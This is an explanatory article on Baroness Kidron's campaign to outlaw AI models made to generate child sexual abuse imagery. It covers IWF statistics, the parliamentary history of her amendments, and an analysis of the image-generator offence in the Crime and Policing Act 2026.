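# Beeban Kidron's campaign to outlaw AI tools that generate child sexual abuse imagery

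## AI-generated abuse imagery and the gap in UK law

Beeban Kidron, Baroness Kidron, is a crossbench (non-party) member of the House of Lords and chairs the 5Rights Foundation, a charity that campaigns for digital services to respect children's rights and needs. From 2024 she pressed the UK to criminalise building, holding or supplying AI models made to produce child sexual abuse material (CSAM), which includes both photographed and generated images and videos of child sexual abuse. The government announced such an offence in February 2025, and Parliament passed it in the Crime and Policing Act 2026.

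Much of the UK evidence on the problem comes from the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a charity that finds, assesses and helps remove CSAM online. *Criminal Justice Bill Report Stage*, an IWF briefing for MPs from spring 2024, noted that Kidron was also lobbying in the Lords for tighter control of AI chatbots.

CSAM made with AI was already illegal in the UK when her campaign began. The software that made it was not.

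### How an adapted model differs from an image

A general-purpose image model learns from a very large collection of captioned pictures and then produces new pictures from written instructions. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller, narrower collection so that it does one kind of task better. Most uses are innocent. For example, an illustrator might want a model that keeps to one style. But offenders fine-tune models on abuse imagery, or on pictures of one particular child. Some then sell these models to other offenders and make significant profits, according to the UK government factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026).

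Fine-tuning leaves the offender with a file of the numbers the model has learned, which contains no viewable pictures. Someone could therefore own a model built for abuse imagery without possessing an illegal image, then produce as many as they liked. The Internet Watch Foundation's *Harm without limits* (2026), a report based on its analysts' work, adds that people can easily copy these files and use them offline, where no company can see or block what they do.

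AI-generated images also make enforcement harder. Police and charities find a good deal of CSAM by comparing files with databases of known images. The device scan that the government describes for use at the border works only this way, so it would miss a newly generated image, which is in no database. Even when a generated image is found and removed, the tool that made it can produce more.

### What the law covered before 2026

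Section 1 of the Protection of Children Act 1978 makes it an offence to take, make or distribute an indecent photograph or pseudo-photograph of a child, meaning anyone under 18. The Act defines a pseudo-photograph as any image that looks like a photograph, "whether made by computer-graphics or otherwise howsoever". This definition is much older than generative AI, but it depends on how an image looks, so a realistic AI image falls under the same offence as a photograph. Section 160 of the Criminal Justice Act 1988 deals with simple possession.

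Section 62 of the Coroners and Justice Act 2009 covers images that do not look like photographs. It made possessing a "prohibited image" of a child an offence, which includes drawings, cartoons and obvious computer graphics. Together, these Acts meant that few AI images of child sexual abuse could be lawful in the UK.

None of them applied to a model, because a fine-tuned model is neither a photograph nor a drawing and does not appear to be one. According to the government, it was illegal to make, possess or distribute the images, but not the models optimised to make them.

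A second gap concerned instructions for making such imagery. Section 69 of the Serious Crime Act 2015 made it an offence to possess a "paedophile manual", an item containing advice or guidance about sexually abusing children. The section defined that abuse by reference to other offences, including those in the 1978 Act, but it expressly excluded pseudo-photographs and did not cover prohibited images. It was therefore illegal to possess a guide to photographing abuse, but not a guide to generating a lifelike picture of the same abuse. The government records that the IWF found guides to generating abuse images in circulation in March and May 2023.

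In its 2024 briefing, the IWF asked MPs to support two new clauses to the Criminal Justice Bill. The Conservative MP Vicky Ford tabled both, with backing from Conservative and Labour MPs. One would have extended the manuals offence to guides for making AI CSAM. The other dealt with chatbots that simulate sexual communication with a child. Neither would have banned the image models themselves.

By March 2025, after the government had announced its offence, the Internet Watch Foundation was describing models and guides as parts of the same problem. Dan Sexton, its chief technology officer, told the MPs examining the Crime and Policing Bill that both "could be shared freely on the internet". The charity's *AI giving offenders 'DIY child sexual abuse' tool* (2025) reports that he also said doubt about what was legal had led some people to do things they would otherwise have avoided. Sexton gave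 no figures for this effect, but his judgement comes from leading staff who read offenders' discussions. It gives a reason for a clear prohibition even where police will rarely find the file.

### What the IWF has counted

The IWF's first systematic study of the problem examined a single dark web forum in autumn 2023. Users had uploaded more than 20,000 AI-generated images there in one month. Analysts selected 11,000 for assessment and judged 2,978 of them, or 27%, to be illegal, comprising 2,562 criminal pseudo-photographs and 416 prohibited images. About six in every seven of the illegal images therefore looked enough like photographs to fall under the 1978 Act. The 27% figure cannot be applied to all 20,000 images, because the analysts chose which ones to assess, and one forum may not represent the dark web as a whole.

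Evidence about models is thinner and comes from individual finds. Sexton told MPs of one case in which analysts found 128 models, each trained on a specific victim. The UK government describes an anonymous webpage with links to models featuring the likenesses of 128 named victims. *Harm without limits* reports that analysts examined another dark web forum in December 2025 and found 202 models. Some reproduced identified victims, and others reproduced child actors or young sports celebrities. These finds prove that a trade in such models exists, but they don't show how many models there are.

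In 2025 the IWF assessed 8,029 AI-generated items as realistic child sexual abuse, of which 4,586 were still images and 3,443 were videos. It had found 13 such videos in 2024. The most widely repeated statistic in the debate, a rise of 26,385%, refers to this increase in videos.

That percentage is so large mainly because analysts found only 13 videos in 2024. Had they found 130, the same 2025 total would have been a rise of about 2,550%. One video fewer in 2024 would have increased the figure by over two thousand percentage points, to about 28,590%. The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI becoming 'child sexual abuse machine'* (2026) gives an earlier count of 3,440 videos, a rise of 26,362%. The effect of a small baseline is most extreme in half-year figures in The Japan Times (2025), where videos rose from two to 1,286 while the number of webpages carrying AI material rose by 400%. A safer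 description, and still an alarming one, is that the IWF's records contained almost no AI videos of this kind in 2024 and thousands in 2025.

Growth rates for the same twelve months are quite different when measured in other units. The Internet Watch Foundation's annual data page *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* gives a combined total of 15,036 images and videos for 2024 and 2025. The page does not state the 2024 totals, so they are calculated here by subtraction.

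| Unit | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports containing realistic AI imagery | 193 | 491 | +154% |
| Videos | 13 | 3,443 | +26,385% |
| Still images | about 6,994 | 4,586 | about −34% |
| Images and videos together | about 7,007 | 8,029 | about +15% |

The Internet Watch Foundation's *'Dangerous' AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) puts the combined rise at 14%. One report can contain a single file or hundreds. Reports held about 36 items on average in 2024 and about 16 in 2025, so the number of reports could more than double while the number of files changed little. The number of still images fell by around a third. The IWF suggests that people making this material may have switched from stills to video as new video models became available, but says this is its analysts' impression and that it does not record such switches.

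The number of still images rose again in 2026. The Internet Watch Foundation's *IWF urges EU action as more AI child sexual abuse images found* (2026) reports that analysts found more AI images in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. Pandey (2026), in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*, gives the counts as 6,310 for the half-year and 4,512 for 2025. The 2025 count is slightly below the 4,586 in the IWF's annual data, and neither source explains the difference. The half-year figure covers only still images and is about 40% higher than either total for 2025.

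These figures do not measure how much AI-generated CSAM exists. The totals depend on where analysts search and what the public reports, so they can rise when analysts search somewhere new, even if offending has not changed. The totals also miss some material. Analysts record an item as AI-generated only when its source or metadata shows that it is, and as the images improve, more of them will pass as photographs. Material that stays on a private device or moves through encrypted channels never reaches the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF). The totals also do not show how many children are depicted, because the same child may appear many times, as the IWF warns in *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*.

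In the same data, the charity classified 1% of the 449,298 abuse images it recorded in 2025 as AI-generated. Because of how analysts classify AI images, that share is better read as a minimum for the IWF's own caseload than as an estimate for the internet.

### Harm to real children and the "victimless" objection

Some victims of AI-generated imagery were abused years ago. The IWF's *Harm without limits* describes a woman it calls Olivia, whose abuser recorded what he did to her between the ages of three and eight. She is now in her twenties. Offenders have trained models on those recordings and shared the models online for free, so new images of her abuse keep appearing. In a 2017 survey by the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, nearly 70% of survivors whose abuse had been recorded said they constantly feared being recognised by someone who had seen the images, and 30% said this had already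 happened. The survey predates current image models, but its findings probably apply to generated images too, since a stranger who recognises a face has no way of knowing which pictures of it are real.

Other victims have never suffered physical abuse. Offenders, and sometimes classmates, turn ordinary photographs of a child into sexual ones. *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff, 2025) cites a survey in which one in ten minors knew of peers who had used AI to make explicit images of other children. It also cites an analysis of financial sexual extortion, in which an offender threatens to release sexual pictures of a child unless paid. Of the reports that made the tactics clear, 11% involved fabricated imagery. In the UK, under-18s can ask for help with sexual images of themselves through a service called Report Remove. Children who believed the images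 were faked made 420 reports to the service in the first half of 2026, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to the CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* (2026). Some of those images may have been faked without AI.

Some people object that a wholly generated image has no victim because it depicts nobody. Some go further and suggest that such images could protect children by giving offenders a substitute for images of real abuse.

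Many of the models at issue in Kidron's campaign have victims before they produce anything, because offenders trained them on recordings of children being abused. Sexton made this point to MPs when he described the 128 models.

The objection is stronger when the image shows an invented child and the model was not trained on abuse imagery. Even then, the image can affect real children. Police who cannot tell that it is synthetic may spend days looking for a child who does not exist, which delays help for a child in danger. Investigators may also dismiss a genuine recording as fake. IWF analysts say they can often identify an image as synthetic only because they know the victim and know that the scene never took place. That knowledge does not help them with an unfamiliar face.

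The evidence on whether AI CSAM reduces or increases harm is weaker than either side tends to admit. The IWF states that nothing supports the idea that it reduces harm, and Ó Ciardha and colleagues argue that it may draw in people who would otherwise have held back, because it seems safer or more lawful. They present this as a risk, and the data so far cannot settle it. In a Finnish survey of 5,171 people who had viewed CSAM, 37% said they had sought contact with a child afterwards. However, the respondents chose to take part, the question covered CSAM of every kind, and there was no comparison group. The Stop It Now helpline, which counsels people worried about their own behaviour, found that 91% of callers who had used AI images had also seen images of real children. This counts against the idea that a separate group is content with synthetic material, but it does not show which kind callers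 saw first, and people who ring a helpline may differ from those who do not.

The UK's Coroners and Justice Act 2009 already criminalised possessing sexual drawings of children, even if no child had posed for them. *Towards a Harms Taxonomy of AI Likeness Generation* (2024) identifies sexual images of children as the only generated likenesses that some countries criminalise even when a person just stores and views them in private. The law is less settled in the United States, where a district court has ruled that the constitution may protect purely private possession of AI-generated CSAM, though not its production.

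## From Kidron's first amendment to the government's announcement, 2024 to 2025

### The police unit and Amendment 291

Kidron learned about the gap in the law from the police. She had hosted a presentation in Parliament by the Online Child Sexual Exploitation and Abuse Covert Intelligence Team (OCCIT), a National Police Chiefs' Council unit that works undercover to track how offenders adopt new technology. The officers talked about AI-generated abuse scenarios in virtual reality, but a few weeks later they told her that their presentation was already out of date. Offenders were now training their own models and producing abuse images to order, sometimes of a neighbour's child or a relative, and the police could not act against the people who built and distributed the models.

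Kidron told the House of Lords this on 24 April 2024. She said the officers had come to her after months of trying to get the Home Office, the interior ministry, to act. Parallel Parliament's *13 Baroness Kidron debates involving the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology* (2024) includes the text from Hansard, Parliament's official record.

In her speech, Kidron introduced Amendment 291 to the Data Protection and Digital Information Bill, a Conservative government bill to revise data protection law. The amendment would have created an offence that a person could commit in four ways.

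| Conduct | Intention that the text required |
|---|---|
| Collecting, scraping, possessing or sharing data | To create or train a model that enables the creation of AI-generated CSAM |
| Using data to create, train or distribute a model that has been trained on CSAM, or that enables the creation of AI-generated CSAM | None stated |
| Collating files or models that, when combined, enable the creation of AI-generated CSAM | None stated |
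| Possessing a model or file | To produce or gain access to AI-generated CSAM |

The definition covered audio, chatbots, written text and avatars as well as images and videos. Penalties would have matched those for the equivalent image offences in the 1978 and 1988 Acts.

Kidron did not explain in her speech why she proposed adding a sexual offence to a data bill, but there are two likely reasons. Lords amendments must be relevant to the bill, and hers was relevant because it made the offence depend on the use of "personal data or digital information". The Criminal Justice Bill would have been a more natural place for the offence, but it was still in the House of Commons, so peers could not yet amend it.

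Viscount Camrose, a junior technology minister, refused the amendment. He told peers that AI-generated CSAM was already illegal. Kidron had said so herself, and it did not answer her point about the models. His objections to the drafting were better. He argued that the amendment would catch legitimate models that offenders had misused without the creators' knowledge, and that it would criminalise people who held lawful files with no criminal intent because someone could combine those files to make CSAM.

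The amendment's text was much wider than Kidron's description of it as "laser focused" on models trained on CSAM or trained to create it. A general-purpose image model may "enable" the creation of CSAM if its safeguards fail, and the second row of the table does not require the developer to have intended this. Courts often read an intent requirement into criminal offences that do not mention one, but a developer could not count on that. All four parts also applied to "priority illegal content", a category in the Online Safety Act 2023 that extends well beyond child abuse. In a letter to peers two weeks later, Camrose (2024) noted that fraud was a priority offence under that Act. The amendment might therefore have covered a chatbot that could write a convincing scam message.

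A redraft could have fixed these faults, but Camrose offered only to meet Kidron. She replied that whoever drafted his response "should be ashamed" and that the police did not have the powers he described.

### A promise lost to the election

The government's position changed within a month. Kidron told the Lords in November 2024 that on 22 May she, Camrose and specialist enforcement officers had received a promise that "the ink was almost dry" on a new criminal offence (Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL] Debate* (2024)). In July she had said, more cautiously, that the offence "was agreed in principle with the Home Office".

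Rishi Sunak, the prime minister, called a general election on the same day as the meeting. The bill had completed its committee stage in the Lords on 24 April, according to UK Parliament's *Lords concludes detailed check of Data Protection and Digital Information Bill* (2024), but it still had stages to pass. It fell when the parliamentary session ended, so the promised offence was not enacted.

The evidence for the promise is mostly Kidron's own word, since the government published no draft. But in a debate that December, she thanked Camrose, by then in opposition, for "agreeing to this at an earlier date", and he did not contradict her when he spoke later in the debate.

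### The second data bill

After Labour won the election, Kidron raised the subject again on 22 July 2024, in the debate on the new government's programme. She listed the offence among the business that the election had cut short and asked ministers to commit to it. She reminded them that Labour's front bench had supported the measures on her list in opposition.

The new government's Data (Use and Access) Bill came before the Lords without the offence. At its first full debate, on 19 November, Kidron said that ministers "must bring forward in this Bill" an offence of possessing, sharing, creating or distributing such models, because it was the first bill that could include one. She did not accept that a text nearly finished in May needed many more months of drafting. Baroness Jones of Whitchurch, for the government, repeated Camrose's point that creating CSAM by any means was illegal, but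 added that the Home Office was "actively and sympathetically looking at this matter". She said that Jess Phillips, the safeguarding minister, would contact Kidron before the bill reached committee.

For the committee stage, Kidron tabled Amendment 203 with the Conservative Lord Bethell, Labour's Lord Stevenson and the Liberal Democrat Lord Clement-Jones. Its text, published on Parallel Parliament, is almost identical to that of Amendment 291, including the parts that Camrose had criticised. Opening the debate on 18 December, Kidron said she expected "good news" from the minister. She told peers that many of the models circulated for free and that more specialised ones cost less than £50 a month.

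Her supporters did not all agree on whom the amendment targeted. Kidron said it did not concern the many services that let users put a public image into a false situation, although she warned careless companies that other laws would apply to them. Bethell wanted it to "create legal jeopardy" for corporations such as Microsoft and Google, according to Parallel Parliament's *All 2 Grand Committee debates in the Lords on 18th Dec 2024* (2024). Both readings were possible because the text depended on what a model enabled. Camrose now supported the amendment but still thought the part about collating files was too broad, since innocent people might gather innocent materials that somebody else later corrupted.

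As Kidron had been told to expect, Jones then promised that the government would legislate in that session of Parliament and that the Home Office would make an announcement early in the new year. Jones gave little detail, so Kidron said she would take it as settled that the law would make it an offence to "make, adapt, possess, supply or offer to supply a CSA image generator". The term would include any service, program or electronic information made, or adapted for use, to create or facilitate CSAM. This wording closely resembles the offence that Parliament later enacted, and its precision suggests that Kidron had seen a Home Office draft, though she did not say so.

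The government's wording also answered much of Camrose's original objection, because a test of whether someone made or adapted a model to create CSAM is much narrower than a test of whether the model can create it. But the term "image generator" covered less than Kidron's amendments, which had listed chatbots, audio and written text.

Kidron withdrew Amendment 203. Neither of her amendments went to a vote, because the Lords considered both in Grand Committee, where peers debate amendments but do not vote. She could have tried again at the next stage, Report, where peers do vote. UK Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL] Running List of All Amendments* (2025) shows that by 16 January she had tabled many amendments for Report, on subjects from copyright to children's data, but had not retabled Amendment 203. She had signed new amendments on sexually explicit deepfakes of adults. The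 December commitment on that subject had not satisfied her, and she had promised to return to it.

Relying on the government's promise delayed the offence from 2025, when the Data (Use and Access) Bill became law, until the Crime and Policing Act 2026. But it also meant the Home Office could draft the offence as part of a criminal justice bill, without having to describe child abuse as a misuse of data.

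### The complaint about Instagram

In June 2024, 5Rights' law firm, Schillings, wrote to Meta, which owns Instagram, and the charity publicised the letter on 25 July. The letter drew on OCCIT reports about public Instagram accounts that shared real and AI-generated sexualised images of children. Some had up to 150,000 followers. According to 5Rights Foundation's *5Rights calls out Meta for ignoring AI-generated child sexual abuse material* (2024), Instagram's features recommended these accounts to other users, and some linked to outside websites where people could buy CSAM or generate their own. The accounts were first flagged to Meta in January. 5Rights said the company did nothing until police made a formal inquiry several months later, and that the same content soon reappeared under slightly different account names.

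On 17 December, the day before peers debated Amendment 203, 5Rights took its complaint to Ofcom, which regulates communications and enforces the Online Safety Act, and to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law. The charity asked both regulators to investigate. It called this an escalation of its "legal action", though no court was involved.

Meta's response is known only from its accuser, 5Rights. 5Rights Foundation (2024) reported that Meta said it had never received the June letter because it no longer monitored the email addresses Schillings had used. 5Rights replied that those addresses had worked before and that Meta no longer offered a public one for reporting content. Meta had also not answered complaints made through the app, including some from police officers. Meta's reported response does not explain why the accounts stayed up after January.

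The police statements that 5Rights published with its complaint were more mixed. A spokesperson for the National Police Chiefs' Council said that each review of Instagram turned up more accounts linking to abuse material. The National Crime Agency agreed that large numbers of such accounts were easy to detect, but noted that Instagram had made nearly 11.5 million reports to the US clearing house for child abuse material in 2023. Meta was evidently detecting a great deal, though it could still have missed or neglected the accounts that OCCIT found. The agency's main concern was Meta's plan to encrypt private messages by default, which would make abuse harder to detect.

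A later investigation by the Brazilian newsroom Núcleo, *Global* (2025), identified 14 Instagram accounts that openly shared AI images of children and adolescents in sexualised poses. Together they had hundreds of thousands of followers. Meta's rules banned such images, but its systems had not caught them. This supports the claim that such accounts were easy to find, but it cannot confirm that Meta ignored earlier warnings.

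Neither Ofcom nor the ICO had produced an outcome on the complaint when the government made its announcement. 5Rights described the complaint again in February 2025, seven weeks after filing it, and mentioned no response from either regulator. Ofcom could hardly have acted by then, since its powers to enforce the relevant duties were only due to begin during 2025.

### The announcement of February 2025

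The press began reporting on the offence early in 2025. PoliticsHome's *Crime And Policing Bill Expected To Criminalise AI Models* (2025) cited sources close to the government who said ministers were considering it for their next criminal justice bill. The article presented the offence as a way to prosecute technology firms, which was closer to Bethell's view of the amendment than to Kidron's.

The home secretary, Yvette Cooper, announced the measures on the first weekend of February. The Crime and Policing Bill would make it illegal to create, possess or distribute AI tools for generating CSAM. It would also ban possession of manuals on making such images, as the IWF had asked, and create an offence for people who run platforms that facilitate CSAM or grooming.

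Kidron called the announcement "a milestone" after "a long fight" and praised the police unit that had brought the problem to her. Leanda Barrington-Leach, executive director of the charity 5Rights, said that the Online Safety Act already required technology to be safe by design and that the government had now "added a clear 'or else'". 5Rights also wanted ministers to consider children in their wider plans for using AI in the economy and public services.

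On 3 February, 5Rights Foundation (2025) prematurely declared that the UK had "just become the first country in the world to introduce laws" against these tools. The government had announced an offence, but the charity itself described the bill as "forthcoming", and it did not become law until 2026.

The UK may well have been the first country to announce an offence written specifically for AI tools of this kind, but it remains unproven that it was the first to outlaw them. 5Rights offered no comparison with laws abroad. Searching for statutes that mention AI would not be enough, because an older offence of possessing equipment for making abuse images might cover a model without naming it.

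### Who brought the change about

OCCIT has the strongest claim to have started the process. Its officers identified the problem and tried the Home Office before taking it to Kidron, as she has repeatedly said. They also supplied the findings behind the Instagram complaint.

The IWF may have proposed the offence before Kidron did. Clement-Jones told the December committee that in October 2023 the charity had recommended an offence of using "personal data or digital information to create digital models or files" for making CSAM. The same words appear in the titles of both of Kidron's amendments. If he had the date right, her text probably came from the IWF or from a source they shared. But the IWF's spring 2024 briefing to MPs did not press for a law on models, so for a time Kidron was pushing harder for one than the charity was.

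Her influence on the Home Office is less clear. Camrose's refusal came only four weeks before the meeting at which the text was supposedly almost finished. Either officials drafted it unusually quickly after the April debate, or they had started before the debate and Camrose's department did not know or did not say. Kidron credited Phillips and the civil servants who "helped make it leap from one Government to the next".

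5Rights said that the new laws followed "mounting pressure" from its campaign, including its Instagram complaint. The complaint is unlikely to have contributed, because the charity filed it almost seven months after the May meeting and one day before Jones made her promise, which Kidron was already expecting.

Kidron turned a police complaint that had stalled inside government into a commitment that ministers had to defend in public. After the first promise lapsed with the election, she could point the new government to the debate in Hansard and to the date of the meeting. A minister, Baroness Levitt, later commended her for "her earlier advocacy" of the offence, in a speech in Parallel Parliament's *All 20 Baroness Levitt contributions to the Crime and Policing Bill 2024-26*. The Home Office might have legislated without her, but the police had already spent months asking it to.

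## The offence of making, possessing or supplying an image-generator

Section 72 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026 contains the offence that ministers had promised Kidron. The Act received Royal Assent, the monarch's formal approval, on 29 April 2026, according to the UK government. Section 72 adds three sections to the Sexual Offences Act 2003: section 46A creates the offence, section 46B sets out most of the exceptions, and section 46C deals with people who run companies. None of the three had taken effect by 25 August 2026.

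### What the offence prohibits

It is an offence to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer to supply a "CSA image-generator", which the Act defines as a thing made or adapted "for use for" creating child sexual abuse images or facilitating their creation. Prosecutors do not have to show that anyone has used it to produce an image.

In the text published by the UK government, "thing" includes a program, information in electronic form and a service. A fine-tuned model is information in electronic form, so the definition closes the gap that the police had described to Kidron. A website that generates abuse images on request is a service, even if its customers never receive the model. The word "facilitating" extends the offence to things that cannot produce an image themselves, such as a collection of images prepared for training a model.

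Section 46A does not mention AI. A "CSA image" can be an ordinary indecent photograph of a child, a pseudo-photograph, or a prohibited image such as a drawing, except for prohibited images in classified films. A hidden camera altered to film children undressing might therefore count as a CSA image-generator. Ministers presented the offence as a response to AI, but its wording should take longer to become outdated because it does not depend on one technology.

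The maximum sentence is five years in prison, a fine or both. Making a single realistic image carries up to ten years under the 1978 Act, so Parliament treated making the tool as less serious than making a picture with it, even though the tool can produce any number of pictures. Offenders sentenced to at least 12 months in prison are also subject to the notification rules commonly called the sex offenders register. UK nationals and UK companies can commit the offence abroad.

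Sections 73 and 74 create matching offences in Northern Ireland and Scotland, also with a five-year maximum. The Scottish offence is narrower because its definition of a CSA image leaves out prohibited images. A model adapted to draw only sexual cartoons of children would be illegal in England, Wales and Northern Ireland but not, under this offence, in Scotland. The UK government's text of section 74 also has no equivalent of section 46C on company officers, but section 73 does.

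### The defences and who must prove them

The prosecution must prove that the thing is a CSA image-generator and that the defendant made, adapted, possessed, supplied or offered it. A defendant who relies on one of the Act's defences must prove it, normally by showing that it is more likely than not true. Some defences apply only to certain kinds of conduct.

| What the defendant must prove | Making or adapting | Possessing | Supplying or offering |
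|---|---|---|---|
| Someone sent it unasked, and the defendant did not keep it for an unreasonable time | No | Yes | No |
| The defendant did not know, and had no cause to suspect, what it was | No | Yes | Yes |
| The defendant acted to prevent, detect or investigate crime, or for criminal proceedings | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The defendant belonged to MI5, MI6 or GCHQ and acted for its functions | Yes | Yes | Yes |
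| The defendant worked for or assisted Ofcom and acted for its online safety functions | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A common legal objection to rules of this kind is that a jury may have to convict someone despite reasonable doubt about whether they knew what they had. The objection is especially strong here because anyone who opens an abuse image can see what it is, but opening a model file may not reveal what it is. One argument for such rules is that a defendant usually knows much better than the police how a file reached their computer. British courts have sometimes softened similar rules on human rights grounds, requiring the defendant only to raise some evidence and the prosecution to disprove it. It is uncertain whether they would do so here.

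Section 46A gives AI researchers no general defence of having a legitimate reason, although Parliament included one in the Scottish offence of possessing abuse manuals and in new pornography offences in the same Act. A university team that obtained an offender's model to study how to detect its output could probably show a crime-prevention purpose, but it would find out whether a court agreed only if someone was charged. The UK government's answer is a separate power for ministers to let approved organisations hold such models for purposes such as testing.

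### A model adapted to depict one child

Suppose a man adapts a model so that it produces sexual images of a neighbour's daughter. He commits the offence by adapting the model and again by keeping it, even if he never generates an image. The defence of ignorance does not cover adapting. He also commits the offence if he offers a copy for sale, even if nobody buys it.

Someone who trains a model on abuse images already breaks the law by possessing them. Section 46A therefore matters most when the offender used only ordinary photographs or has since deleted the training images. It also matters for a buyer who has only the finished model.

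Prosecutors may find it difficult to prove what a model was adapted for. A model trained on holiday photographs of a child could belong to a parent who wants to illustrate a storybook, and the Act does not prohibit models of children's likenesses. Prosecutors would need other evidence of purpose, such as the defendant's messages or images he had already made.

### A file sent unasked

Someone who receives the same model in a group chat possesses it as soon as they control the file. To use the defence for unsolicited material, they must prove that neither they nor anyone acting for them requested it, and that they did not keep it for an unreasonable time. The Act does not set a number of days, so what is reasonable would presumably depend on when they noticed the file and what they did next.

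Forwarding an unsolicited image-generator to a friend, even as a warning, would be supplying it, and the defence for unsolicited material does not cover supply. Handing it to the police would probably fall under the defence for detecting crime.

Someone who deletes the file from a phone may still possess it if a copy remains online. In guidance on the Act's pornography offences, the UK government says that possession generally means custody or control, and includes images in cloud storage. The guidance does not cover section 46A, but "possess" is undefined both there and in the pornography offences, so courts are likely to give it much the same meaning.

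### A site that hosts an uploaded model

A site that stores a model that a user uploaded arguably possesses it, and arguably supplies it by letting others download it. Section 46B protects the site if the user was not acting under its authority or control, the site did not know what the file was when it arrived, and the site promptly removed the file or blocked access once it knew. Networks that merely carry data, and services that keep temporary copies to speed up delivery, have separate protection.

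The law treats hosts more leniently than individuals. A person who supplies a model cannot use the ignorance defence if they had cause to suspect what it was, but a host loses its protection only if it actually knows. A site could therefore overlook obvious warning signs without committing this offence, although it may have other duties under the Online Safety Act. A specific report from the IWF would normally give the site the necessary knowledge, and it would then have to act "promptly", which the Act does not define.

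This exemption covers only the storage of users' information. A court would probably not let a site rely on it if the site also runs an uploaded model and sends the resulting images to visitors.

When a company commits the offence, section 46C makes its directors and managers guilty too if they consented or connived, which broadly means that they knew about it and let it happen. The same rule applies to partners and to people who manage unincorporated groups. Carelessness is not enough, so a director who never asked what users were uploading would be hard to convict. A director who read reports about abuse models and chose to leave them online would be at real risk of conviction.

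### The developer of a general-purpose model

A company that develops a general-purpose image model can expect some people to misuse it. The UK government says in its factsheet that the offence "will not criminalise AI developers" and is aimed at offenders who optimise models specifically to make them better at producing abuse material.

The Act contains no exemption for developers, so the assurance depends on the words "made or adapted for use". Those words most naturally refer to the purpose for which somebody made or changed a tool. A company makes a general-purpose model to produce pictures of all kinds, and a stranger's later misuse does not change that purpose. If being able to produce abuse images were enough, ordinary cameras and photo-editing programs would be CSA image-generators.

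The defences support this reading. Someone who makes or adapts a generator cannot plead ignorance of what it was, which makes sense if only people with the prohibited purpose can be guilty of making one. If the offence also covered models that were merely open to misuse, a customer who obtained such a model could plead ignorance but its innocent developer could not, which Parliament can hardly have wanted.

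The assurance is therefore sound for the case that worried Viscount Camrose in 2024, in which offenders misuse a legitimate model without its creator's knowledge. It is probably sound even if the creator knows about the misuse, because knowing about it is different from making the model for that purpose.

However, it is too broad as a statement about all AI developers, because a developer that built a model to produce abuse images would be guilty. Section 46C is written on the assumption that companies can commit the offence, and a law firm's briefing, Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime with new duties, criminal liability* (2026), also describes it as applying to individuals and companies. The factsheet's list of prohibited acts includes adapting a generator but omits making one.

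The Act does not contain the word "specifically" either, and it does not say whether producing abuse imagery has to be a model's main use. A jury could well convict someone who adapted a model to produce every kind of sexual image, removed its safeguards against depicting children, and advertised it to customers who plainly wanted abuse imagery. The outcome is harder to predict for a developer who removes the safeguards to allow adult content and does not care what else the model will produce. A court would decide that case on the words of the Act and would give a factsheet little weight.

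The opposite objection is that the offence demands too little of large companies. Lord Bethell had wanted Kidron's amendment to expose corporations to legal risk. Section 46A gives them little reason to improve their safeguards, because weak safeguards do not by themselves show that a company made its model for abuse.

The offence also leaves out people who use an unaltered general-purpose model. Whether possession is an offence depends on what the model's maker or adapter intended it for, regardless of the possessor's own plans. Someone who downloads an unaltered model to make abuse images does not commit this offence by having it, though they commit an older one as soon as they make an image. Kidron's amendments would have criminalised possessing the model with that intention, even before any image was made. If general-purpose models become good enough that offenders no longer need adapted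 ones, section 46A will cover a shrinking share of cases.

### The separate offence on nudification tools

Parliament was stricter with developers in section 99 of the same Act, which covers "nudification" tools that turn an ordinary picture of someone into a fake intimate one. Under the text published by the UK government, a person commits an offence by making, adapting, supplying or offering a thing for use as a generator of fake intimate images. The test is whether a reasonable person, considering all the circumstances, would think that was what they were doing. A developer could not avoid liability simply by claiming a different purpose.

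The developer has a defence if it can prove it took all reasonable steps to stop people using the tool to create such images without the subject's consent. This gives companies a legal reason to build safeguards.

Part of the difference from section 46A is easy to justify. Adults can consent to intimate images of themselves, so a tool for making them may have a lawful use that safeguards could protect, whereas a tool made for child abuse images has none. But this does not explain why section 46A has no reasonable-person test. Such a test would have made it easier to convict a developer whose denials were implausible, and harder for the government to give developers the assurance it did.

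The nudification offence in section 99 is weaker in other respects. Its maximum sentence is three years, and it does not prohibit possessing a nudification tool, whereas possessing a CSA image-generator can lead to five years in prison under section 46A.

### Manuals and abuse sites

The Act also deals with the guides that the IWF had found. Section 75 extends the existing manuals offence in England, Wales and Northern Ireland to advice on creating pseudo-photographs and prohibited images. The maximum sentence remains three years. Section 76 creates a Scottish offence with the same maximum.

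One of the guides found in 2023 explained how to build a model from existing abuse images. The Scottish offence expressly covers advice on committing the new image-generator offence, so it clearly applies to such a guide. The wording for the rest of the UK refers to creating the images themselves. It should cover the guide too, since people build these models to create images, but the defence could more easily argue that it doesn't.

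Section 77 makes it an offence to provide, maintain, moderate or control access to an internet service, or to help people share content on one, intending to facilitate child sexual exploitation and abuse. The maximum sentence is ten years, twice the maximum for possessing or supplying a generator. According to the UK government, prosecutors had usually charged people who ran abuse sites with indecent image offences, which did not always match the seriousness of what they had done. Because the offence requires intention, it does not cover a company whose service offenders use without its knowledge, but it would cover somebody who set up a site to trade in abuse models.

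### When the offence takes effect

Parliament left the start date to three authorities, so the offence could begin on three different dates. Under the commencement rules published by the UK government, a UK minister chooses the date for England and Wales, Northern Ireland's Department of Justice for section 73, and the Scottish Ministers for section 74.

The nudification offence came into force on 29 June 2026. The Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) gave police guidance on it in October. On 25 August, the image-generator offence still had no start date in any part of the UK, and neither did the measures on manuals and abuse sites.

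The position is certain only up to late August. A third set of commencement regulations for the Act appeared on 4 September, and these or later regulations may have brought section 72 into force. Powell, in *MOJ circular*, reported on 9 November that sections 104, 105, 107 and 137 had taken effect. The circular concerned child abduction and pornography, so its omission of section 72 does not show whether that section was in force.

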